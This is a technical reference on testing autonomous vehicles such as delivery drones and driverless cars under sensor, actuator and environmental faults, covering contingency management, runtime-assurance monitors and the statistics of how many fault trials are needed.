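# Testing how autonomous systems handle internal faults and changing environments

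## Faults, changed surroundings and what a test programme must show

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings, chooses what to do and acts without a person in continuous control. Examples include delivery drones, driverless cars, crewless ships and software agents that operate other programs. Test and evaluation means running planned trials of such a system and using the results to judge whether it is fit for use, which is done by engineers and regulators. Most trials begin in nominal conditions, in which every part works and the surroundings are what the designers expected. An anomalous condition is any departure from nominal conditions, whether a fault inside the system or a change outside it.

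Whether a condition counts as a departure depends on the system's operating domain, meaning the places, weather, traffic and other conditions in which it is approved to operate. If a drone is approved to fly in light rain, drizzle is nominal and a downpour is anomalous.

### One flight and one frozen reading

An imaginary delivery drone with six electric motors leaves a depot with a two-kilogram parcel, cruises 60 metres up at about 30 metres a second, hovers over a back garden eight kilometres away, drops the parcel from four metres and flies home. A satellite receiver supplies its position, a lidar (a sensor that times the reflections of laser pulses) measures its height, gyroscopes and accelerometers track its motion, and cameras check that the drop zone is clear. A supervisor at the depot monitors the flight over a radio link but cannot steer the drone manually. The drone's figures are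 close to those of Amazon's MK30, which carries up to 5 pounds at up to 73 miles an hour within a radius of about 7.5 miles, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*.

Halfway to the garden, the satellite receiver freezes and keeps sending the same position with fresh time stamps. *System Failure Injection*, part of the documentation for the open-source drone autopilot PX4, lists this condition as "stuck" and notes that it can happen when a sensor malfunctions.

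The defect in the receiver is the fault. It produces an error, which is a wrong state inside the system. Here, the position in the flight computer falls 30 metres further behind the drone's true position every second, so after ten seconds it is 300 metres out. If nothing detects the mismatch, the computed distance to the garden never shrinks, and the drone flies past with the parcel still aboard. This wrong behaviour of the whole system is the failure.

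*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as a departure of the delivered service from correct service, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. The word "adjudged" matters because somebody has to decide where in a chain of causes to stop, and people can disagree about that.

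A fault does not always cause a failure. If the receiver had frozen while the drone was still on its pad, the repeated position would have been correct, and the fault would have stayed dormant until take-off. A pre-flight check that tested only whether the position was plausible would have missed it. In the air, comparing the reading with a second receiver, or with the speed tracked by the accelerometers, can expose the error early enough for the computer to switch to a good source. A tester therefore has to freeze the reading while the drone is moving and record the computer's internal state as well as the flight path.

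Which term applies also depends on the level of the system being examined. The receiver is itself a system, and a bug in its firmware might have caused its frozen output. Avižienis and colleagues describe a chain in which the failure of one component is a fault for the next component that depends on it.

### What breaks inside

Sensor faults differ in how the reading relates to the true value. Let p(t) be the drone's true position along its route at time t, and let the fault begin at t₀.

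| Sensor fault | Reading | On the delivery flight |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | none | The computer must navigate on its other sensors |
| Bias | p(t) + b | With b at 5 metres, the parcel lands 5 metres from its mark |
| Drift | p(t) + c(t − t₀) | At 0.1 metres a second from take-off, about 27 metres out at the garden |
| Delay | p(t − τ) | Half a second late means 15 metres behind in cruise, nothing in a steady hover |
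| Frozen value | p(t₀) | 30 metres further out every second in cruise |

Dropout is usually the easiest of these to notice, since the messages stop. The others all yield numbers that look reasonable.

An actuator turns a command into force or motion. The drone's actuators are its motors with their propellers. An actuator can stick, lose strength or respond late. *A Testbed for Real-Time Autonomous Vehicle PHM and Contingency Management Applications* (Tang, Hettler and colleagues, 2011) lists such faults for a small four-wheeled robot. A seized motor, a failed timing belt and a burst tyre have the highest criticality scores in the list, above a worn bearing or a slow leak.

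Whether the computer detects a fault can matter as much as the fault itself. In PX4, the same motor failure leads to quite different flights depending on whether the software detects it. If it does, the software that shares out thrust stops using the dead motor and adjusts the opposite one to match. If it doesn't, it keeps sending commands to a motor that produces no thrust.

*Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* (2026) puts sensor and actuator faults into one model:

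x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + Eₐ fₐ(k) + d(k)

y(k) = C x(k) + Eₛ fₛ(k)

Here x(k) is the drone's state at time step k (such as its position, speed and tilt), u(k) the commands, y(k) the sensor readings and d(k) an unknown disturbance. The matrices A, B and C describe how a healthy drone moves and how its sensors register that motion, while Eₐ and Eₛ specify which actuators and sensors the faults affect. An actuator fault fₐ changes where the drone goes, but a sensor fault fₛ changes only the readings, at least until the controller acts on them. For the frozen position reading, fₛ is the old position minus the true one. Conventional methods assume a fault of constant size, and the 2026 paper allows for slow change, which suits wear and sensor drift. A reading that freezes in cruise fits neither assumption, because fₛ changes quickly as the drone moves.

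Communication faults are the loss, delay or corruption of messages, whether on board or over the radio. Loss of the radio connection between a vehicle and its operator is called lost link. Its effect depends on what the link was used for. A delivery can continue if staff at the depot were only monitoring the drone, but if the supervisor has to approve each drop, the drone will reach the garden without permission to release the package.

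Computing faults range from a dead processor to an ordinary bug. Some build up slowly, such as memory leaks and accumulated rounding errors, which Avižienis and colleagues class as software ageing. A worn bearing affects one drone, but a bug is present in every drone with the same software and in any backup computer that runs the same code. Avižienis and colleagues therefore accept identical spares as protection against hardware faults, but call for separately designed ones against bugs that recur reliably.

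The symptoms usually have more than one possible cause. The 2025 survey *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* lists unexpected delays, abnormal motion and degraded communication as signs of software faults, hardware faults and network disconnection alike.

### What changes outside

The drone's surroundings can change even when all its parts are working. Wind pushes it off course and drains the battery. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reviews camera, lidar and radar problems. The camera problems include glare, a low sun, raindrops on the lens and the loss of contrast in fog. Radar is less affected by poor visibility, but its signals can bounce off nearby structures and produce ghost targets.

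Terrain affects the load on a vehicle as well as what it can see. Tang and colleagues simulated the changing load indoors by connecting three resistors across their robot's battery. The onboard computer switched the resistors to produce eight load levels as the robot crossed imaginary terrain defined by a map.

Other changes affect the outside services that a system uses. Avižienis and colleagues call these services the infrastructure, and include satellite positioning, communication links and power. The drone may lose its satellite position between tall buildings even though its receiver works. Other examples are a charging pad without power and a failed mobile-network mast.

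Other people and their machines also change a drone's surroundings. Somebody may walk into the garden with a dog while the drone hovers. In October 2025 two MK30s struck the same crane boom in Tolleson, Arizona. FLYING reports, citing preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, the US accident investigator), that the first drone last broadcast an altitude of about 200 feet, its planned altitude. Because cranes move, a route that was clear when it was planned may later be blocked.

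### Rain on a lidar

Rain scatters and weakens laser pulses, so a lidar in rain has a shorter range and returns fewer points. An ageing laser diode also shortens the range. The two causes can produce similar data in the flight computer, but only the diode's loss of range is permanent. Weather can also do lasting damage inside a sensor. Possenti and colleagues list temperature changes that shift a sensor's calibration, and water that gets into the housing and causes a short circuit.

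Among road-vehicle standards, ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, while ISO 21448 covers hazards from the limits of equipment that is working as designed. On a strict reading, rain is a condition that triggers a limitation, not a fault. Possenti and colleagues follow common practice in machine perception research and use "fault" for both malfunctions and conditions such as rain, because both corrupt the sensor's output. The 2026 drone equations have the same ambiguity, since they add a gust d(k) and a weakened motor fₐ(k) in the same line. A controller that has only the resulting motion as evidence may be unable to tell them apart.

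A real case shows how hard the sorting can be. On 16 December 2024, two Amazon MK30 drones being tested in Pendleton, Oregon, cut power to their propellers in mid-air four minutes apart, one at 217 feet and the other at 183. According to *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal that drew on NTSB documents, faulty lidar readings had led the software to register a landing, and a software update had made the sensors more susceptible to rain. The chain is clear enough: a fault in the altitude sensing, an error when the software falsely registered "landed", and a failure when the motors stopped.

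According to FLYING, the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB record, gives the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update. The final finding deserves more weight than the earlier documents, so this looks like an internal computing fault that first accounts blamed partly on the weather. Outside conditions can still cause errors in the same kind of sensor. Amazon has written that dust around Phoenix could, in "extremely rare cases", have given the MK30 a wrong reading of its position relative to the ground.

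The earlier MK27 model also had two contact switches that closed when it touched the ground, and one of Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that two of its three sensors had to agree before the drone registered a landing. Amazon calls the report misleading and rejects the inference that the old switches would have prevented the crashes. Using both kinds of sensor still provides redundancy. Rain and dust do not cause false readings in a contact switch the way they do in a laser, so the two are unlikely to fail together.

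According to Avižienis and colleagues, an external fault can harm a system only through an internal weakness, which they call a vulnerability. A failure in the rain may therefore be caused by both the rain and the software, so a test programme needs to vary both.

Someone can also cause many of these conditions on purpose. A jammer blocks satellite positioning just as a row of tall buildings does, and Avižienis and colleagues call a malicious external fault an attack. The drone's best response may be the same in either case, but the testing is different. Engineers can at least try to estimate how often rain or worn bearings will occur, while an attacker picks the worst moment and changes method when the defence improves. Security testing, which is a separate field, deals with attackers. The rest of this reference covers accidental conditions.

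### When nobody is flying

If the position on a moving map freezes, a pilot on board looks out of the window, notices that the river is not where the map shows it and flies by eye. The map's requirements did not have to cover the pilot's response.

Pilots' organisations rely on this point. After the final report on Alaska Airlines Flight 1282, which lost a door plug shortly after take-off from Portland, ALPA (2025), a pilots' union, credited the crew's training and "quick thinking" with saving all 177 people aboard. ALPA campaigns against taking pilots off the flight deck, so it has a stake in the argument, and one good outcome doesn't show how often improvisation works. Avižienis and colleagues also list operators' attempts to overcome an unforeseen situation among the sources of faults.

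When there is no pilot on board, something else has to do the pilot's improvising. Tang and colleagues wrote in 2011 that, without timely pilot intervention, a vehicle needs its own means of detecting faults and adapting to them, a set of functions now known as contingency management. A supervisor at the depot is a poor substitute for the pilot. The vehicle flies 150 metres in the five seconds it takes the supervisor to notice a problem and react, and if the link is lost the supervisor cannot react at all. Instead of a pilot looking out of the window, the vehicle compares camera images with a stored map, and it uses a search routine to pick a field to land in. Somebody has to specify, write and test each of these functions, which is why the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes safety responsibility as shifting from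 the user to the designer, developer and tester.

### Two questions to answer separately

A test programme has to establish both whether the system does its job and what it does when it cannot, because good performance can hide bad behaviour when the system fails.

Two drone models might each complete 999 of every 1,000 deliveries. On the remaining flight, a fault makes delivery impossible, and the drone should reach a safe state, such as standing in an empty field with its motors off. The first model does this nine times in ten and the second five times in ten. Their delivery records are identical, but the first crashes once in 10,000 flights and the second once in 2,000.

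Ordinary flying is slow to reveal how a drone handles rare faults. Amazon reports 5,166 test flights of the MK30, totalling 1,300 hours. A fault that occurred at random once every 10,000 hours on average would have an 88% chance of not appearing in that time (e^−0.13 ≈ 0.88). Amazon says its crews cause faults deliberately, using software to stop a motor or disable the main flight computer at different points of the mission. More flight hours would not remove the need to choose which faults to test and when, since IDA, a US defence research institute, considers it impossible for the normal sequence of tests to cover every decision context that an autonomous system could face.

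Even a single flight can need two separate verdicts, one on whether the drone avoided a hazard and one on how it responded after hitting it. In November 2025 an MK30 in Waco, Texas, clipped an internet cable while climbing after delivering a parcel, then made what Amazon calls a "safe contingent landing".

The two answers also trade off against each other. A drone that lands at the first doubtful reading will rarely crash, but it will deliver few parcels. Testers therefore need both results from the same version of the system at the same settings. Otherwise, a developer can improve one figure by worsening the other without anyone noticing.

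## How contingency management works and how it is measured

Contingency management determines what the delivery drone does when it cannot finish a delivery. It has six steps: detect the anomalous condition, isolate its cause, estimate the drone's remaining capability, choose a response, carry it out, and confirm that the drone has reached a safe state. A tester who records only the outcome will learn that the drone crashed, but not which step went wrong.

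Engineers already had fault-tolerant control, which adjusts a vehicle's low-level controls after a fault. If the left engine of a twin-engined drone weakens, for example, the autopilot can use the rudder to stop the nose from swinging. Tang and colleagues worked on a broader approach called automated contingency management. It can change the mission as well as the controls, and uses predictions of how a fault will develop as well as a diagnosis of its present state. NASA researchers have since pursued a similar idea for aircraft that carry people and cargo within cities, starting with *Intelligent Contingency Management for Urban Air Mobility* (Gregory, Campbell and colleagues, 2020). The requirements listed in Gregory (2025) include that an aircraft must keep flying if it physically can, and end its mission gracefully.

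### From the first sign of trouble to a safe state

Detection usually means comparing two things that should agree, such as the frozen satellite receiver and a spare one. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes a check that, with the default limits, reports a problem in flight when two receivers' positions differ horizontally by more than 5 metres for 2 seconds. The wait screens out brief glitches but delays the alarm.

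The disagreement shows that something is wrong, but identifying the faulty receiver takes further evidence, such as the speed tracked by the accelerometers. Tang and colleagues demonstrated this kind of reasoning on a four-wheeled robot fitted with valves that could let air out of its right-hand tyres. A soft tyre makes the robot turn when it is commanded to drive straight, and the gyroscope registers the turn. The onboard software could use this error and the wheel sensors to identify which side had the soft tyre, and then whether it was at the front or rear. If a pressure sensor shows a flat tyre while the robot drives perfectly straight, the sensor is more likely to be faulty than the tyre. This distinction matters because a robot with a faulty pressure sensor can carry on.

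Estimating the remaining capability involves a forecast. The robot's software predicted battery life and tyre leakage with particle filters. These carry many guesses about a part's condition forward in time and give more weight to those that fit the readings. Such a forecast is very uncertain because there are no future measurements to correct it, and a pessimistic one can cause a mission to be aborted unnecessarily.

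Wind alone can upset a simple estimate. With a tailwind of 10 metres a second, the delivery drone covers the eight kilometres to the garden in 200 seconds, but the flight home into the same wind takes 400. If it arrives with half its charge left, it will come down halfway home. PX4 has a better rule, which compares the time needed to get back, including the climb and the landing, with the flying time left in the battery. According to the manual, however, PX4 may have no estimate of the time left if nobody has entered the battery's capacity. The early return then never triggers, and no warning appears. A tester will not find this problem by checking the rule on a correctly configured drone.

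The possible responses run from carrying on as normal to deliberately bringing the drone down.

| Response | On the delivery flight | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Switch to the healthy receiver and deliver | A substitute for whatever has failed |
| Reduce speed or task | Fly slower, or skip the drop | Enough thrust and charge |
| Ask a human | Hover while the supervisor decides | The radio link, and a supervisor who is free |
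| Divert | Fly to a nearer landing site | Position, a list of sites, some charge |
| Return | Fly back to the depot | Position, an open route, charge for the whole way |
| Stop | Land on the spot | Control of the descent, and clear ground below |
| End the flight | Cut the motors and open a parachute | The parachute and its trigger |

The drastic responses generally need less of the drone to be working, so they can serve as fallbacks for the milder ones. If a multicopter loses its position estimate on an autonomous flight, PX4 first tries to return, which requires a valid global position. If it can't, it lands, which requires only a local estimate, and with no position estimate at all it descends. For most failures, PX4 holds position for a set time before acting so that an operator can step in. This helps only if an operator is free, and a power cut across a city can leave many vehicles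 needing help at once.

Engineers have to write all these rules in advance, but Ortiz, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drones that Think on their Feet* that no such set can anticipate everything a drone might meet. In a simulated city, they used large vision-language models (AI models that take in both images and text) to assess the surroundings and choose manoeuvres for a sudden landing. This approach could cover situations that no engineer thought of, but it is harder to test because there is no list of rules to check.

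A system's response to a fault can hide the evidence of that fault. When PX4 detects a failed motor, it keeps the motor marked as failed until the drone disarms, because the response may switch the motor off and make it look healthy again. A fault can also make a system wrongly register that it has reached a safe state, as when the two drones in Oregon registered a landing because of a faulty height reading. Confirmation should therefore come from a sensor that the original fault cannot have affected. A steady hover is not a safe state, since the battery is still draining.

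### Runtime assurance

The chain so far depends on the main software to handle the fault or call on something that can. Runtime assurance adds protection against unsafe behavior by that software. A simple, separately checked monitor watches the system and takes over when the main software approaches an unsafe condition.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with a case from May 2016 in which the "main controller" was a student pilot. The pilot passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS predicted that the jet would hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the desert.

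The usual design, called Simplex, combines the main controller with a monitor, a switching rule and a backup controller. The main controller can be as complicated as its developers like, and may include a neural network that nobody can verify. The backup does much less, perhaps only braking or levelling the wings, so engineers can check it thoroughly. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers also don't have to repeat that check whenever the main controller changes. The design also protects crews and equipment during trials of an unproven controller.

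The switching rule is the delicate part. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything, but no braking can save it. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish states that break no rule at present from states in which the system can still avoid breaking one. For a vehicle approaching an obstacle at distance d and speed v, with maximum braking a, recovery is possible as long as

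d ≥ v² / 2a

If the delivery drone can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 90 metres to stop from cruise. A rule that switches to the backup controller at 50 metres would act too late to prevent a crash. *Certified Control* (2021) describes the Simplex solution of switching at the edge of the recovery region, the set of states from which the backup can always recover the system.

A real monitor also checks only at intervals. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) gives a rule for this and tests it on a surveillance drone. Every Δ seconds, the monitor computes all the states the drone could reach in the next 2Δ seconds under any commands. If any of those states is unsafe, the monitor switches to the backup. One Δ covers the time until the monitor next runs, and the other gives the backup a chance to act before the drone leaves the safe region. With a check every 0.15 seconds,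 a drone flying at 30 metres a second travels 9 metres in two periods, and its braking distance is added to that.

The main controller regains control only once the drone is well inside the safe region, which prevents rapid switching between it and the backup. The battery rule works the same way. Let b be the present charge, c the most charge the drone could use in 2Δ, and L the charge needed to land from its maximum height. The backup lands the drone as soon as b − c < L, and the main controller regains control only when the battery is above 85%.

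On one short course, the drone took 10 seconds with the main controller alone, 24 with the backup alone and 14 with runtime assurance, but using the main controller alone could lead to collisions. Desai and colleagues then simulated 104 hours of flight, in which the main controller was in charge more than 96% of the time. The backup took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times, but the drone also crashed 34 times. In every crash, the monitor switched correctly but the computer did not run the backup program in time. If the two counts don't overlap, the backup avoided failure in 109 of 143 dangerous situations, or 76%. The mathematical proof of safety assumed that every program would run on schedule, but the ordinary operating system did not keep to the schedule. Desai and colleagues think a real-time operating system would avoid these crashes.

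The proof also assumes that the drone's estimate of its own position is accurate. If the satellite receiver freezes, a monitor that uses the same receiver will compute the distance to the wall from the wrong position and detect no danger. This kind of runtime assurance protects against bad decisions, but it protects against bad sensing only if the monitor has its own reliable source of data.

Switching outright between controllers can be abrupt, so *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. The software repeatedly simulates the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state and finds the smallest safety margin along the way. A number λ then sets the blend, from 0, where the pilot's command passes through unchanged, to 1, where the backup has full control. The team tested this on a modified F-16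 in fourteen scenarios over five flights, with limits on altitude, g-force and area. The system kept the aircraft within all the limits, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. These flights are good evidence that the method can contain dangerous commands on a full-sized jet, though they didn't test what happens when a sensor feeds the monitor false data.

### What runtime assurance costs

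False interventions may be the most serious drawback where people can switch the system off. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot indicated that pilots would probably disable it after a single unnecessary pull-up. The developers ranked "do no harm" first among its requirements, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. To decide what counts as interference, they had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt uncomfortable. Based on these flights, the developers did not count an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

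Another drawback is that simulating a recovery many times a second takes processing power that small or old vehicles may lack. The Department of Defense guidebook also lists the added complexity and the extra verification that the monitor needs as drawbacks.

The same guidebook calls defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time a significant challenge. Engineers can compute the boundary in advance, but for a complicated vehicle the computed safe region tends to be much smaller than the true one, so the monitor intervenes too early. The vehicle can instead simulate its recovery on board, but longer predictions are more sensitive to noise and model errors. Faults add to the difficulty because they can change where the boundary should be. If a damaged motor halves the drone's braking to 2.5 metres per second squared, its stopping distance doubles to 180 metres, and a boundary drawn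 for a healthy drone is 90 metres too close to the wall.

### The measures, and one fault against the clock

A test programme can quantify the chain with six measures. In the formulas, N is the number of runs with an injected fault, and t is a point in time.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Detection probability | P_D = detected faults / N |
| False-alarm rate | r = false alarms / fault-free hours |
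| Detection delay | T_D = t(alarm) − t(fault) |
| Time margin | T(available) − T(safe), where T(safe) = t(safe state) − t(fault) |
| Recovery probability | P_R = runs that continue safely or reach a safe state / N |
| Share of the mission kept | M = tasks completed with the fault / tasks completed in the fault-free baseline |

The time available runs from the fault to the latest moment at which the response could still end safely. It depends on the situation as much as on the drone, so testers have to state the fault and the conditions when they report P_R. They also need enough runs, since a drone with a true P_R of about 0.75 could still recover in ten runs out of ten.

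A false-alarm rate given per check can look misleadingly low. A monitor that runs ten checks a second and wrongly raises the alarm once in a million checks gives one false alarm about every 28 hours of flight.

Recovery probability combines several parts of the chain:

P_R = P_D × P(recovery if detected) + (1 − P_D) × P(recovery if missed)

If a drone detects 90% of faults, recovers from 95% of those, and survives 20% of the missed ones by luck, P_R is 0.875. Perfect detection would raise it by 0.075, to 0.95. The remaining shortfall of 0.05 comes from faults the drone detects but fails to recover from.

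Suppose the receiver freezes while the drone is cruising, 150 metres before a planned left turn and with an airfield fence 300 metres straight ahead. The thresholds for comparing the receivers are PX4's, and the other figures are illustrative. Braking from cruise speed at 5 metres per second squared takes 90 metres and 6 seconds, so the drone must start braking within 210 metres, or 7 seconds, of the freeze. If it starts at that limit, it stops at the fence 13 seconds after the freeze.

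The positions reported by the two receivers differ by 5 metres in under 0.2 seconds, and the alarm follows at about 2.2 seconds. With 1 second allowed for identifying the frozen receiver and 0.3 seconds for acting on the result, the drone has flown for 3.5 seconds and covered 105 metres. If it has identified the frozen receiver, it switches to the other one, makes the turn and completes the delivery. If it can't tell which receiver is right, it brakes and comes to a stop at 9.5 seconds, 105 metres short of the fence and with 3.5 seconds to spare. Landing from 60 metres at 1.5 metres a second then takes another 40 seconds, but the battery sets the deadline for that.

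Now suppose that the drone keeps cruising for five seconds while the supervisor tries and fails to determine which receiver to trust. The detection delay is the same as before, but the drone begins to brake at 8.5 seconds, after 255 metres, and stops 45 metres beyond the fence. PX4 avoids this delay in braking by holding position first, but its default response to a disagreement between receivers is only a warning, which would let the drone fly over the fence.

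### When the response does the harm

Emergency landings are risky, since the drone may come down in a pond, on a road or on a person. Serious faults are also rare, so an emergency-landing function's false-alarm rate can matter more than its detection probability. Suppose a fault that would always crash the drone occurs once in 10,000 flight hours, and the function saves the drone nine times in ten. It then prevents 0.9 crashes per 10,000 hours. If it also orders an unneeded landing once every 1,000 hours, that adds ten landings over the same period, and the function causes more crashes than it prevents if more than 9% of them end in a crash.

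Stopping can be dangerous on a road, but a test that scores "vehicle stationary" as a safe state would count any stop as a recovery. For example, a driverless car might lose a camera on a motorway and stop in its lane just beyond a bend. A driver approaching from behind at 30 metres per second, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, needs 120 metres to stop (45 while reacting and 75 while braking). If the bend hides the car until the driver is 100 metres away, the driver will hit it.

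A return route can become unsafe during the flight if the wind changes direction or a crane swings across it. Settings can also conflict. PX4 lets operators draw an inner boundary inside the outer limit of the flight area, but it does not check whether the alternative landing points lie within the inner boundary. A drone returning to a landing point outside that boundary will trigger the boundary's response on the way, and may stop and hover instead of landing.

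Developers can limit some of this harm by restricting when a response may act. PX4 has a function that switches a winged drone to hovering flight when it can no longer fly on its wings. Operators can set a maximum height for this switch, because a long descent in hover can drain the battery and itself cause a crash. Auto GCAS must not start a recovery if a system that supports it has failed. Otherwise, bad data from the inertial navigation system, which tracks the jet's motion and attitude, could lead it to roll the jet upside down and pull into the ground. Each restriction also needs a test, because it removes the protection in some conditions.

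### Faulty commands on a simulated motorway

A vehicle can also stay safe and still fail at its job because of a bad instruction. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (June 2026), Tsai and Hariri tested whether runtime assurance could catch such instructions. They used the driving simulator highway-env and gave a car a mission with checkpoints, a goal, restricted zones and a fuel budget. They injected three kinds of fault into the high-level commands. A checkpoint fault made the car reach a required checkpoint late or bypass it. A restricted-zone fault sent it close to a forbidden area or through it. A future-infeasibility fault delayed it until it might no longer be able to finish within its fuel budget.

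Tsai and Hariri's monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if any predicted state would be unsafe or would make the mission impossible. A fallback controller then keeps the car in its lane and slows it down. Tsai and Hariri compared six versions of the system, four of which appear here, and ran each version 108 times.

| Version | Missions completed | Detection rate | Fallbacks per run |
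|---|---|---|---|
| No runtime assurance | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 0.44 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Monitor of the present mission state | 0.44 | 0.41 | 30.3 |
| Look-ahead monitor of driving and mission | 0.73 | 0.59 | 5.4 |

The 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.09 for the first two measures, so the improvement from 0.44 to 0.73 is much larger than sampling error would explain. Success also rose, from 0.28 to 0.75, in a smaller trial of 36 runs per version in which a neural network trained for motorway driving supplied the commands. The success rate of 0.44 without any protection means that many of the injected faults did not ruin the mission. For the same reason, a detection rate of 0.59 does not mean that the monitor missed 41% of the ruinous faults.

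Detecting problems helped little without enough warning. The monitor that checked the present state detected a problem in 41% of runs and triggered the fallback about 30 times per run, but the car completed no more missions than it did without a monitor. Tsai and Hariri found the same pattern when they varied how far ahead the look-ahead monitor predicted. With one step, its detection rate for future infeasibility was highest, at 0.97, but the car completed only 52% of missions. With four steps, the detection rate fell to 0.86 and the car completed 72% of missions. Predicting further ahead added almost nothing.

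To measure false rejections, they ran missions without injected faults and calculated the share of feasible commands that the monitor rejected. The rate was 1% with one step of prediction, 8% with four, 11% with six and 2% with eight. The drop at eight steps is probably chance. The success rates in these fault-free runs are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests only about six runs for each setting. Some missions failed even without injected faults.

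Tsai and Hariri also examined 30 failures of the look-ahead version. In all of them, the fallback had taken over but could not rescue the mission. Dense traffic played a part in 21, and a difficult arrangement of checkpoints in 18. They conclude that the main limit is the ability to recover, not detection, although they count 9 failures in which detection was late or absent. The fallback could only stay in lane and slow down, which is little help to a car that has to change lanes through heavy traffic to reach its next checkpoint. They class 24 of the failures as driving safety failures, but don't separate the dangers that the fallback created by slowing down from those it failed to prevent. They propose adding stronger recovery control and a way to replan the mission.

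## Choosing the conditions and the number of trials by analysis

An operator can lose a drone on a perfectly ordinary flight, or because something went wrong and the drone failed to recover. The total loss rate L adds up both kinds of loss:

L = L₀ + Σ hᵢ (1 − Rᵢ)

L₀ is the loss rate in nominal conditions, hᵢ is how often anomalous condition i occurs, and Rᵢ is the recovery probability for that condition. The sum runs over all the anomalous conditions. With illustrative numbers for the delivery drone, 100,000 flight hours look like this:

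| Condition | Occurrences | Recovery probability | Drones lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | – | – | 1 |
| Lost link | 200 | 0.99 | 2 |
| Frozen satellite receiver | 50 | 0.90 | 5 |
| Motor failure | 10 | 0.50 | 5 |
| Total | | | 13 |

Making nominal flight flawless would save one drone in 13. Raising the recovery probability for motor failures from 0.5 to 0.9 would save four.

Ordinary test flights would barely reveal any of this. Over 1,000 hours, the expected number of losses is 0.13, so there is an 88% chance of no losses. Even if the drone never recovered from a motor failure, that chance would be 84%.

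Trials that induce a condition can estimate Rᵢ but not hᵢ, which has to come from sources such as radio logs and maintenance records. If the link drops twice as often as the engineers assumed, they will lose twice as many drones to it as they predicted, however good their recovery trials were. The equation also treats the conditions as separate events, so two faults that make each other worse need their own term.

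### Fifty-nine lost links

The drone in the table loses its link once every 500 hours on average, so 1,000 hours of ordinary flying should include about two lost links. Suppose that two occur and the drone recovers both times. If q is the chance that it fails to recover, it will get through n lost links in a row with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which that probability falls to 5%:

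q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 2, the bound is 78%, so two recoveries out of two are compatible with a drone that crashes after 75% of lost links. If testers induce 59 lost links and the drone recovers every time, the bound falls to 5%. Waiting for 59 links to be lost naturally would take about 29,500 flight hours.

A 5% bound is still loose for an event that happens 200 times in 100,000 hours, because it allows up to ten losses. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 trials without a failure. If testers accept one failure, they need 93 trials instead of 59 for the 5% bound.

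For rarer conditions, inducing the fault is nearly the only option. A motor failure expected once every 10,000 hours has a 90% chance of not occurring in 1,000 hours of flight. If 59 induced motor failures caused no losses, they would put an upper limit of about 5 per million flight hours on the rate of losses from this cause, provided the estimate of how often motors fail is right. Establishing the same limit by ordinary flying would take about 600,000 hours without a loss.

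Driverless cars have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide sufficient evidence of safety as measured by deaths and injuries. Cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at 95% confidence, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the report.

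Aviation often sets far stricter targets. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. Even if testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. Inducing faults solves part of this problem, because testers no longer have to wait for the fault. It doesn't help with failures that occur when nothing has broken, or with conditions that nobody thought to induce.

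The 95% in these bounds means that a drone with a q above 5% has less than a 5% chance of passing all 59 trials. The probability that a drone which passed has a q of 5% or less also depends on what engineers knew about it beforehand. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) use conservative Bayesian inference to include such knowledge in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can support, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below some limit, and the method then uses the least favourable assumptions compatible with them. This can reduce the testing needed, but only if the design gives strong grounds for confidence before the vehicle goes on the road.

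### When 59 runs are not 59 trials

Running the lost link 59 times in a simulator would be much cheaper. But if the simulation is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same result, the 59 runs amount to a single trial. Butler and Finelli explain that this is because software doesn't wear out, and for a given input and internal state it is either right or wrong. The randomness comes from the surroundings, which supply different inputs at different times.

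A simulator can provide real trials if testers randomly choose new values for the wind, the battery charge, the drone's position and the moment of the fault for each run. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) describes a technique of this kind, statistical model checking, which treats every randomised run as a trial that either succeeds or fails. Testers have to draw the conditions with the same frequencies as in service. If they varied only the gusts, the runs would show how the drone copes with lost links in gusts, but only at one position and one battery charge.

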